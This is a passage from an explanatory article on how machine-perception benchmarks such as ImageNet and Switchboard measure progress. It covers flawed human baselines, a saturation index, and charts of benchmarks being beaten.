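# Progress in machine perception and the fear that human-task benchmarks are running out

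## What is a human-task benchmark, and when is it used up?

Machine perception is the ability of a computer system to extract information from images, video, sound or other sensor data. Computer vision and speech recognition are its best-known branches, though engineers also build sensors and software for touch, taste and smell. Researchers measure progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every system gets the same photographs or recordings and receives a numerical score for its answers, so researchers can compare systems.

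A human-task benchmark tests machines on things people do, such as naming the object in a photograph or writing down what a speaker said, and compares the results with human performance. Since 2012, machines have matched or passed the human score on many tests of seeing and hearing, and later on tests of language, mathematics and computer use. Some observers conclude that the tasks on which people demonstrably do better are running out, and that general capability is near. General capability means competence across most tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they don't agree on a definition. Others reply that the tests are narrow and the human comparisons weak. Much of the dispute comes from loose use of terms, especially "human-level" and "saturated".

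### One photograph from ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest that began in 2010, illustrates how such a test works. In its classification task, a system has to assign the object in a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The organisers gave competitors about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train their systems on. Another 100,000 formed the test set, the part of a benchmark used only for scoring. Competitors received these images without labels and sent their systems' answers to a server for marking, because a system trained on the right answers could have scored well by memorising them.

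*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains its scoring rule with the example of a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple. Each photograph in the test set has only one label, because marking every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. This one is labelled "strawberry", but a system cannot know which fruit the label names, so the organisers let it offer up to five categories and accept the answer if "strawberry" is among them. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among a system's five guesses.

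If a picture shows an apple and a strawberry but is labelled only "strawberry", a system that guesses "apple" first and "strawberry" second is right under top-5 error but wrong under top-1 error, which counts only the best guess. The organisers tried both measures, along with one that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three ranked the competitors in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error.

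A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on a benchmark under stated conditions, and the conditions matter a good deal. ImageNet's figure of 5.1% top-5 error comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, with the list of categories and 13 sample pictures of each on the screen. A second person, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues report that in nearly half of the second person's errors, the annotator failed to spot the right category on the list, which is different from failing to recognise what is in the picture.

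Human parity means that a system's score equals the human baseline on one benchmark, not that the system matches people's ability in general. Even on ImageNet, parity depends on which person sets the baseline, since a system with an error of 8% would beat one of these two people and lose to the other.

### Baseline, ceiling, ranking, mastery

When people say that a benchmark has fallen, they may mean that a system has reached the human baseline, that scores have reached the test's ceiling, that the test can no longer rank the best systems, or that machines have mastered the task. Each of these can happen without the others, with one partial exception.

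A model can beat the human baseline on a benchmark and still have room to improve. In the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which tests systems on open-ended questions about pictures, the best model scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, almost 16 points below the maximum. These figures come from *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI about that year's AI Index, its annual statistical survey. A benchmark can also still rank systems that beat the baseline. If one scores 84% and another 90%, the second is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) therefore decline to define saturation by human performance in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language benchmarks.

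The ceiling is often lower than 100%. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, about 0.3%. On such images, a system with perfect vision can score only by luck. A test can still rank systems after one of them reaches the ceiling. If one model scores 99% and the next four score between 80% and 90%, the leader has almost nothing left to gain, but the test still clearly separates it from its rivals. A system can also reach the ceiling on a test with no human baseline. Many benchmarks have none, or have several that disagree. Where somebody has measured a baseline, however, a system at the ceiling has at least equalled it, since people cannot score above the ceiling either.

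A benchmark can fail to rank the best models even when their scores are well below the maximum. LiveBench is a test of language models whose makers renew the questions regularly, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, its five best models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another, which was too close to establish which was best. A test can also be too hard to rank models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) sets out a model in which a question separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do. Questions that all of them solve or all of them fail give no information about their order, so a test on which every system scores zero cannot rank them, even though none has beaten it.

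In these cases the scores no longer rank the models, but the answers may still contain information that distinguishes them. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They took questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly and kept only newer models' correct solutions, so the newer models had identical scores. They then tried to predict from the written-out solutions how the newer models would do on harder questions. Using a language model to compare the solutions in pairs reduced the prediction error to less than a fifth of the error from using scores alone. The method is not yet dependable. When the team repeated the exercise on earlier periods in mathematics and science, it did no better than the scores in four cases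 out of ten. Judge models from late 2024 also underrated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Mastery is the hardest of the four to establish, because a score is only indirect evidence of it. A model can score well by using a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues cite work on multiple-choice tests in which models picked the right option without reading the question. A model can also score well on a test but perform poorly in use. In the 2023 Stanford interview, Vanessa Parli, who directed research programmes at the institute, observed that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks and still gave its users wrong answers. That example is dated, but the distinction between test scores and performance in use still holds.

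A model can also master a skill without getting a top score. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software, and automatic checks decide whether each repair works. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working repairs, so even a flawless programmer would have lost marks. Sometimes, though, scores cluster at the top because the benchmark was a valid test of a clearly defined skill and the models now have that skill.

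### A definition of saturation

Researchers use "saturation" for at least two of these four events. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of model scores, uses the word both for a best score above 90% and for a spread between contemporary models that shrinks to zero. LiveBench is saturated only in the second sense, because its best score is 79% but its leading models score close together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, gives priority to the loss of spread, which it says happens often but not always near the top of the scale. It rejects any fixed score as a general criterion.

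In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and those models are approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as far as it can be inferred from observed results. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

Stagnation may come from a limit that all current models share, from noise in the measurement, or from a fault in the test. A stagnated benchmark is worth keeping because a new kind of model can end the stagnation; the paper gives models built around reasoning or tool use as examples. A saturated benchmark has no room left to measure improvement, so its makers have to extend or retire it. Stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice, as the paper acknowledges, because reliable estimates of a test's noise and true ceiling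 are rare.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number using the scores of the five best models on a benchmark, from $s_1$ (the best) to $s_5$. They chose five because most leaderboards list about five to seven recent strong models.

They begin with the noise in a single score. A model that gets a share $s$ of the questions right would have got a slightly different share on another set of questions of the same kind, and the standard error estimates the size of that wobble:

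$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the textbook formula for a proportion. The paper's default is $\alpha = 0.5$, which treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the textbook formula the largest would have such small errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. So the exponent was chosen to reduce the effect of test size and was not measured.

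The noise in the gap between the first and the fifth model combines the noise in both scores, and dividing the gap by that noise gives the normalised range $R$:

$$SE_{\Delta} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}$$

$R$ is a ratio of signal to noise. A small value means that the leaders differ by no more than chance would produce. The index then squeezes $R$ into the range from 0 to 1:

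$$S = \exp(-R^2)$$

If the five models tie, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. If the gap equals its standard error, $S$ is 0.37, and if the gap is twice its standard error, $S$ is 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, a gap of 0.02, or 20 questions. The terms $s(1-s)$ are 0.0736 and 0.09, which add up to 0.1636. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the effective number of questions is 31.6, the standard error of the gap is 0.072, and $R$ is 0.28, which gives an index of 0.93, "very high". If only $\alpha$ changes, to 1, all 1,000 questions count, the standard error falls to 0.013, $R$ rises to 1.56, and the index is 0.09, "low".

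Real benchmarks behave similarly. The table adds LiveBench and three others: MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Akhtar and colleagues published the values at $\alpha = 0.5$ for these four, based on leaderboards at the time, and the values at $\alpha = 1$ follow arithmetically from the same figures.

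| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth model (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.93 (very high) | 0.09 (low) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (border of moderate and high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

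Whether a benchmark is called saturated therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much a question should count. That judgement affects the labels more than the order of the benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 across their 60 benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. They report that most of the moves were to a neighbouring bin, whereas the invented example moves three bins. Their main result, that nearly half of the 60 are saturated, depends on the default setting. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the index to seven tests of writing and gives the same default.

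A low saturation index does not mean that the test can rank the models, so we can't conclude that $\alpha = 1$ is the honest setting and 0.5 a misleading one. Under the paper's separate criterion for ranking, two models are statistically alike if their scores differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. In the invented example with $\alpha = 1$, that limit is 2.5 points and the first and fifth models differ by 2.0, so they count as alike even where the index is 0.09. The formula may also overstate the noise. It combines the two models' errors as if they had been tested on different questions, but both answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong, which makes the gap between them more reliable than the formula implies. Question-by-question results would show whether this is so, but a leaderboard of total scores does not include them.

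A larger limitation is that the formula has no term for the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best observed score, which the best model always matches by construction. The index therefore measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, and they describe its condition as stagnation. A high index is good evidence that a benchmark's scores no longer rank the best models. Other evidence is needed to tell whether those models have reached the human baseline, reached the benchmark's ceiling or learned to do the task.

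Exhaustion is the feared point at which people no longer clearly beat machines on any affordable test. Nobody could then measure a difference between machines and people or tell how far machines had progressed.

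## How did machines reach human scores in vision and speech, and were those scores sound?

The best system in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Five years later the best systems were below 5.1%, the error of the better of the two people the organisers tested. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals do. The progress was real, but the human scores were poorly measured, and when other researchers retested people more carefully, the people often did better than the machines.

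### Seven years of the ImageNet contest

| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet has two scores because its makers submitted two kinds of entry. Russakovsky and colleagues report an error of 16.4% for the version trained only on the contest's photographs, and 15.3% for a version also trained on a larger ImageNet release from autumn 2011. The second-best team in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

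Until then, the leading entries had worked in two stages. First, formulas written by engineers turned each picture into a list of measurements, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. A learning algorithm then learned which combinations of measurements matched each category. Only the second stage learned from the labelled photographs, so it could not recover information the formulas had discarded.

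AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, took raw pixel colours as input and learned the measurements as well. It is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each slide small filters over the output of the layer below and record where each filter's pattern occurs. During training, the network predicts a category, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the label and slightly adjusts the numbers in every filter to reduce the error. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that the first-layer filters of a later network of this type had mostly become detectors of edges and textures. Training had produced roughly what engineers used to write by hand, and the higher layers built on it.

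AlexNet needed a great deal of labelled data, because a network of its size can memorise a small collection. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and about 1.2 million training photographs, or some 50 numbers per photograph. To guard against memorising, the team used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also needed fast hardware, so they used graphics processors, chips that do very many multiplications at once. Combining this type of network with this hardware was new, though each had been used before. A convolutional network called LeNet dates from 1998, and the University of Amsterdam's team had trained a conventional classifier on a graphics processor in 2011. Other teams copied the combination at once. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years together, and the vast majority of their entries used deep convolutional networks.

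The next gains came largely from networks with more layers. These deeper networks were hard to train for two reasons, and a team at Microsoft dealt with both in 2015.

The first problem was that signals faded as they passed through the layers. If every layer multiplies the size of a signal by $\beta$, then $L$ layers multiply it by $\beta^L$, which soon becomes tiny or enormous unless $\beta$ is close to 1. AlexNet's successors used rectifiers, units that pass on positive signals and set negative ones to zero. A common method for choosing the random starting weights did not account for this zeroing. Compared with the corrected method that He and colleagues derived, it shrank signals by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. When they trained a 30-layer network both ways, training stalled completely with the old method and succeeded with the new one.

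The second problem appeared once deep networks did train. In December 2015 the same team, He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), reported that an ordinary network of 34 layers had a top-1 error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for one of 18 layers. The deeper network also did worse on its own training photographs, so memorising was not to blame. In principle it could have copied the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but the training procedure did not find that solution. Suppose a block of layers ought to turn an input $x$ into $H(x)$. The team had the block learn only the difference, $F(x) = H(x) - x$, and added the input back at the end:

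$$y = F(x) + x$$

A block that isn't needed now only has to push $F(x)$ to zero, which is easier than learning to copy its input. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and the team could build a 152-layer network, ResNet. Alone, it had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation set, whose labels competitors are allowed to see. Several such networks combined had an error of 3.57% on the test set and won the 2015 contest.

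Kaiming He and colleagues claimed to have beaten the human figure in February 2015, with an error of 4.94%. That was ten months before ResNet, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) names as the first system to do so. The 4.94% result also came from pooling the answers of several networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%, higher than the human annotator's.

### How big a jump was AlexNet?

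AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on how fast AI is advancing, has tried to measure the 2012 jump in years of earlier progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. At that pace, the 2012 winner would have had an error rate of 23.4%. AlexNet's was 16.4%, which is 7 points lower, or about three years of progress at that pace.

A straight line is a poor model for an error rate, because cutting an error from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which gives four years, and with its reciprocal, which gives six. None of the three methods gives ten years, the size of jump the study was designed to detect. AlexNet's other score, 15.3%, gives about three years with the straight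 line, five with the logarithm and seven with the reciprocal.

The trend before 2012 consists of only two contests, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its shape is unknown. The years after 2012 are more informative. Relative to the previous year's winner, the winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 47% in 2015. AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was therefore proportionally smaller than those of 2014 and 2015, and it looks more like the start of several fast years than an isolated leap.

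### The person behind the 5.1%

The annotator with the 5.1% error was Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, according to Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*. He labelled about one image a minute. Some took him only a moment, but identifying a breed of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes of searching through the sample pictures.

Russakovsky and colleagues examined Karpathy's roughly 76 mistakes and those GoogLeNet made on the same 1,500 photographs. In 28 cases Karpathy had confused similar animals or other closely related categories, an easy mistake when the list has well over a hundred breeds of dog. In another 18 he had not known, or had forgotten, that the right category was on the list. So about 60% of his errors came from not knowing the categories well enough. GoogLeNet made only 7 errors of the first kind. Its typical errors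 were visual, with 22 involving very small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13 involving colour-filtered pictures. Karpathy missed no object because it was small or thin. His error rate of 5.1% and GoogLeNet's 6.8% are close but reflect rather different weaknesses.

The sample was also too small to support the claim of February 2015. With 1,500 images, the margin of error around the person's 5.1% error rate is about plus or minus 1.1 points, so He and colleagues' 4.94%, only 0.16 points lower, is statistically a tie. ResNet's 3.57% lies outside the margin, so under the contest's rules a machine had clearly beaten this one person by the end of 2015. He and colleagues warned against reading their result as a victory over human vision in general.

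The machines had a further advantage because their answers were pooled and the people's were not. Both annotators were wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 images they had both labelled, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. The 2.4% figure overstates how well the pair would do in practice, because somebody would have to know which of them to believe. It also comes from just five failures, two of which Russakovsky and colleagues blame on wrong labels. But the two people tended to make different mistakes, so several people working together would probably have done better than either alone.

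*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports how people scored without Karpathy's practice. Five people, the researchers and some friends, took the test on the web page Karpathy had built. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample, and with no time limit, each worked for as long as their patience lasted.

Machines passed the median beginner (19% error) in 2012. They passed the contest's second annotator (12.0%) in 2013, the best of the five beginners (11%) in 2014, and Karpathy in 2015.

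AI Impacts uses such dates to calculate crossing times, meaning how long machines took to go from beginner to expert human level. By its count, image classification took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to reach that of a trained one. The first figure counts from LeNet in 1998, long before ImageNet existed. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, counts from the first ImageNet contest in 2010 and treats a system as a beginner once its error is about twice the trained person's. It finds three years to beginner level and two more to Karpathy's level. The step from beginner to expert was short in both counts. For limit hold 'em, a form of poker, the same project counts more than 14 years from the first serious program to better-than-average play, and another 18 until a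 program was unbeatable in 2015. This comparison is loose, since being unbeatable at poker is a far higher bar than matching one student who had practiced on 500 images. A crossing time may be short partly because nobody had looked for the top of the human range.

### Scoring the photographs again

The contest's scoring also distorted the comparison. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, and a system that cannot tell them apart can still score a point on any turtle photograph by naming all five. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) therefore used a measure they call multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per photograph and accepts it if it names anything the photograph shows. For a picture of a strawberry and an apple, either answer is right.

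A fair comparison of people and machines needs a much better answer key. Three of the researchers spent three months marking as right or wrong 182,597 answers that 72 existing models had given for about 40,000 photographs. They found that 18% of the photographs from the original validation set had more than one correct label. Five of the team then trained to take the test themselves. They practised for about two months, drilled one another on terriers, stingrays and marmots, took advice from an experienced dog-show judge and wrote a labelling guide of some 400 pages. In the test, each labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original validation set and half from a newer collection. They could consult 100 sample pictures per category, compared with 13 for Karpathy.

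The table shows who does better under each scoring method. The multi-label rows use the photographs from the original set. Shankar and colleagues do not list animals separately, so the animal row is an estimate based on their other figures.

| Scoring | People | Best system | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 error, five untrained people | 19% (median) | 16.4% (2012) | machine |
| Top-5 error, Karpathy | 5.1% | 3.57% (2015) | machine |
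| Multi-label accuracy, all categories | 91.9% to 97.3% | 95.5% (2020) | three of five people |
| Multi-label accuracy, without dogs | 94.2% to 98.7% | 96.0% (2020) | four of five people |
| Multi-label accuracy, objects only | 97.0% to 99.1% | 95.0% (2020) | all five people |
| Multi-label accuracy, animals only | about 85% to 95% | about 96% (2020) | machine |

Across all categories, the best person and the best model performed about equally well. The person's lead is barely statistically significant, and choosing the best of five people after seeing their scores exaggerates it. The difference between objects and animals is much clearer. All five people beat the model on the 590 categories of objects, such as cups and nails, and the model probably beat all five on animals. Nine of the ten photographs that all five people got wrong showed dogs, and the tenth showed a monkey. Of the 27 photographs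 that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects.

Under the new multi-label scoring, all five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman vision appeared. By this measure, models matched people on ImageNet in about 2020 rather than 2015. The people also scored about the same on the newer photographs, whereas every model did worse.

The five contestants had helped to write the answer key, which may have favored them. Three had seen the test photographs while preparing it, and all five took part in a final review. As precautions, those three stayed away from the data for six months, nobody could look up their own answers during the review, and the reviewers judged human and model answers mixed together. The two contestants who had never seen the photographs before also beat the best model. Still, five colleagues who had trained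 together and shared one guide probably agreed with one another, and with their own key, more often than five outsiders would have.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, examined the labels rather than testing people. They showed each doubtful photograph to five crowd workers, who said which of up to eight candidate labels applied. They then looked at cases where a model's answer differed from the original label and only one of the two was right by the new labels. The original label was usually right when compared with early models, but the best recent models were right more often than the label, so the original test could mark a model's correct answer as wrong.

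Models had also gained points by learning quirks in ImageNet's labels. More than three quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and any of these is a correct answer. A system that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time in this category, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which correct answer ImageNet's labelling process tended to favour, which is not a visual skill. Beyer and colleagues found that a one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Shankar and colleagues found instead that old and new scores rose together almost perfectly, perhaps because most of their models were older.

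Estimates of how many labels are plainly wrong also differ. The contest's organisers had estimated 0.3%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, put the figure at 6% or more for the validation set, after an algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked them. If the test set is similar, SENet could have reached its 2.25% error in 2017 only by including the wrong label among its five guesses for more than half of the mislabelled pictures. Having five guesses makes this easier, because a wrong label is often close to the right one. But when error rates are this low, a lower one doesn't necessarily mean better vision.

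Machines have since improved on the fairer scoring as well. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of the remaining mistakes, found that the best models scored above 97% on multi-label accuracy, about level with the best of the five people Shankar and colleagues tested. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers missing from the answer key. But 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so the models still made blunders that hardly any person would make.

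### Telephone conversations

Speech recognition has its own standard test. Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which strangers discuss a set topic. Researchers usually test on it together with CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. The measure is the word error rate, which compares a transcript with a reference transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

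$S$ is the number of words the transcript replaces with others, $D$ the number it leaves out, $I$ the number it adds, and $N$ the number of words in the reference. If the speaker said "he was in the car" and the transcript reads "he is in car now", the transcript has one error of each kind in five words, a rate of 60%. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2021) recall in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* that early systems got more than half the words of such conversations wrong.

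Researchers long took the human error rate on Switchboard to be about 4%. When a team at Microsoft looked for the source of this number, it found only a reference to a "personal communication". The team therefore made a new measurement, reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). Microsoft sent recordings every week to a transcription company, where one person typed a transcript and a second listened again and corrected it. One week the team included the test recordings without identifying them. The professionals' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the team declared human parity.

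The lead on Switchboard was tiny. That part of the test has about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 20 words. IBM, which was building a rival system, doubted the human figures and commissioned its own. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Three experienced transcribers each transcribed everything independently, and a fourth, more senior one checked their work. The first three listened to each passage three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, not counting the check.

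| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |

On Switchboard, IBM's system beat one of the three transcribers and lost narrowly to the other two. On CallHome, no system came close to a careful person's accuracy. Even the weakest of the three transcribers had an error rate of only 8.7% before anyone checked the work. Saon and colleagues attribute the gap between the two companies' human error rates on CallHome to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out many more words. IBM had an interest in refuting a competitor, but its human figures also showed that its own system had not reached parity, which makes them more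 credible.

The two companies measured different things. Microsoft's figure shows how accurate an ordinary transcription service is, and a system that equals it can compete with that service. IBM's shows how accurately people can transcribe when they take their time. Although their paper's title made a broader claim, Xiong and colleagues openly described their number as the error rate of a trained professional doing routine work. They cited earlier studies in which very careful transcription had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick transcription 9.6%.

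Switchboard was also an easier test for machines than it looked. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight other conversations. Most of the other training data also consisted of conversations between strangers, which is one reason IBM's system made almost twice as many errors on the calls between friends and relatives as on Switchboard. The best human transcriber's error rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.8%.

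Microsoft's researchers later qualified the claim. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* concludes that systems are "approximating" parity if they have enough training data that matches the test. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who had both worked on the original paper, acknowledge a debate about how to measure human performance on this test.

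Word error rate treats every word alike, so a missing "not" counts as much as a missing "the". Some of the human errors it counts are barely errors. On CallHome, the best transcriber's most common substitution was between "oh" and a hesitation sound, and ten more errors were mix-ups of "yeah" and "yep". Xiong and colleagues found that people and machines made much the same mistakes, except with hesitations such as "um" and acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". Listeners need to tell these apart, because people say "uh-huh" to let the other person go on and "um" to ask for time. Because equal averages can hide such differences, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, compared which kinds of words people and machines add or leave out, and how predictable those words are from their context.

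### What a sound human baseline requires

Researchers who publish a human baseline have to state which people it represents. None of the ImageNet figures represents people in general, since those tested were a graduate student, a second annotator with less practice, five researchers who had written the answer key, and some friends of AI Impacts. Yet Stanford's AI Index for 2024 still gave 2015 as the year machines passed the human baseline in image classification, as Karlsson complains. The complaint is fair, but the essay's conclusion that machines do not beat people at recognising images goes too far the other way, because it depends heavily on the results of 2020 and on three pictures that fooled one commercial program.

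A comparison between people and machines also has to state how hard the people tried. On CallHome, the difference between routine and careful human transcription was larger than the difference between the two companies' systems, so a paper's choice to report only one of them can largely determine whether people or machines appear to win. If the machine is allowed practice, reference material or pooled answers, the people should be allowed them too, or the comparison should state that they were not.

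Shankar and colleagues recommend three changes for ImageNet. Researchers should accept every correct label, report results for dogs, other animals and objects separately, and test on newly collected photographs as well as the old ones. Reporting categories separately would help on almost any test. On ImageNet, a single average hid that people were better on some categories and machines on others, so which of them scored higher overall depended on how many dogs the test contained.

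Finally, a baseline needs enough answers, and collecting them takes a lot of work. To show that an error of 4.94% is lower than his own 5.1%, even with the machine's score taken as exact, Karpathy would have had to label about 73,000 images instead of 1,500. At his pace of one a minute, that would take about 1,200 hours. Shankar and colleagues' participants needed a median of 36 hours to label 2,000 images, after two months of practice. The team wanted to test more people but could not find a way to persuade outsiders to do that much work, so the researchers labeled the images themselves.

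## Are benchmarks being used up faster than before?

ImageNet lasted five years before a system beat Karpathy's score, and telephone speech lasted about two decades before Microsoft claimed parity. Several tests published since 2018 have lasted little more than a year. Benchmark lifetimes seem to have shortened, but much of the evidence comes from lists of famous tests that systems have already beaten, which would show a speed-up even if there had been none.

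### The chart that spread the idea

The best known of these lists is a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), with a line for each of several popular benchmarks running from the first published result towards the human baseline. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues wrote that machines used to need decades to pass people on a benchmark but had come to do so routinely within a few years. Douwe Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 on the blog of Contextual AI, a company that sells language-model products to businesses. Henshall presented it to TIME readers in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. The statistics site Our World in Data has its own version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which covers twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023.

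The tests use different units, so the chart converts every score to a common scale. If the first baseline is 0 and the human baseline is 100, the formula is

$$P = 100 \times \frac{X - B}{H - B}$$

where $X$ is the system's score, $H$ the human baseline and $B$ the starting point. For $B$, Contextual AI takes the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The original chart runs from −1 to 0 instead, which changes only the labels on the axis.

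For AlexNet, the starting point is the 2010 winner's error of 28.2%, and the human baseline is Karpathy's 5.1%. AlexNet's error of 16.4% closed 11.8 of the 23.1 points between them, so $P$ is 51. ResNet's error of 3.57% gives a $P$ of 107. For a more recent benchmark, *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from about 12% to 66.3%. People score 72.35%, so $P$ for the latest result is 90.

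The starting point $B$ affects how steep a line looks but not the date it reaches 100, because a system that equals the human baseline gets 100 whatever $B$ is. Changing the human baseline does change the date, as the two ImageNet annotators' scores showed.

The scale also doesn't show how many points a system had to gain to match people. If people score 90% on a test, the line goes from bottom to top with a gain of five points when the first model scores 85%, but sixty points when it scores 30%. Other things being equal, models will match people sooner on the test with the smaller gap, and a reader couldn't tell why from the chart.

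Our World in Data also replaced the names of the tests with names of skills. GLUE, a set of language exercises, became "language understanding", and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, became "predictive reasoning". A line that crosses the human level shows only that a model has matched the human score on one test, but these labels make it look like mastery of a skill.

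Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to make nearly the opposite point. They warned that models were far from human ability with language and that the tests measured it poorly. As a remedy, they proposed Dynabench, a website where people write examples that a model gets wrong and other people get right. In an earlier project of this kind, models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another got no more than 50% on examples written to defeat such models. Guessing would give 33%. Examples selected because models fail them will always produce low scores, so the 50% is no fairer a measure of everyday ability than the 90%.

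### Nine lifetimes

| Benchmark | Task | Launched | What ended its useful life | Lifetime |
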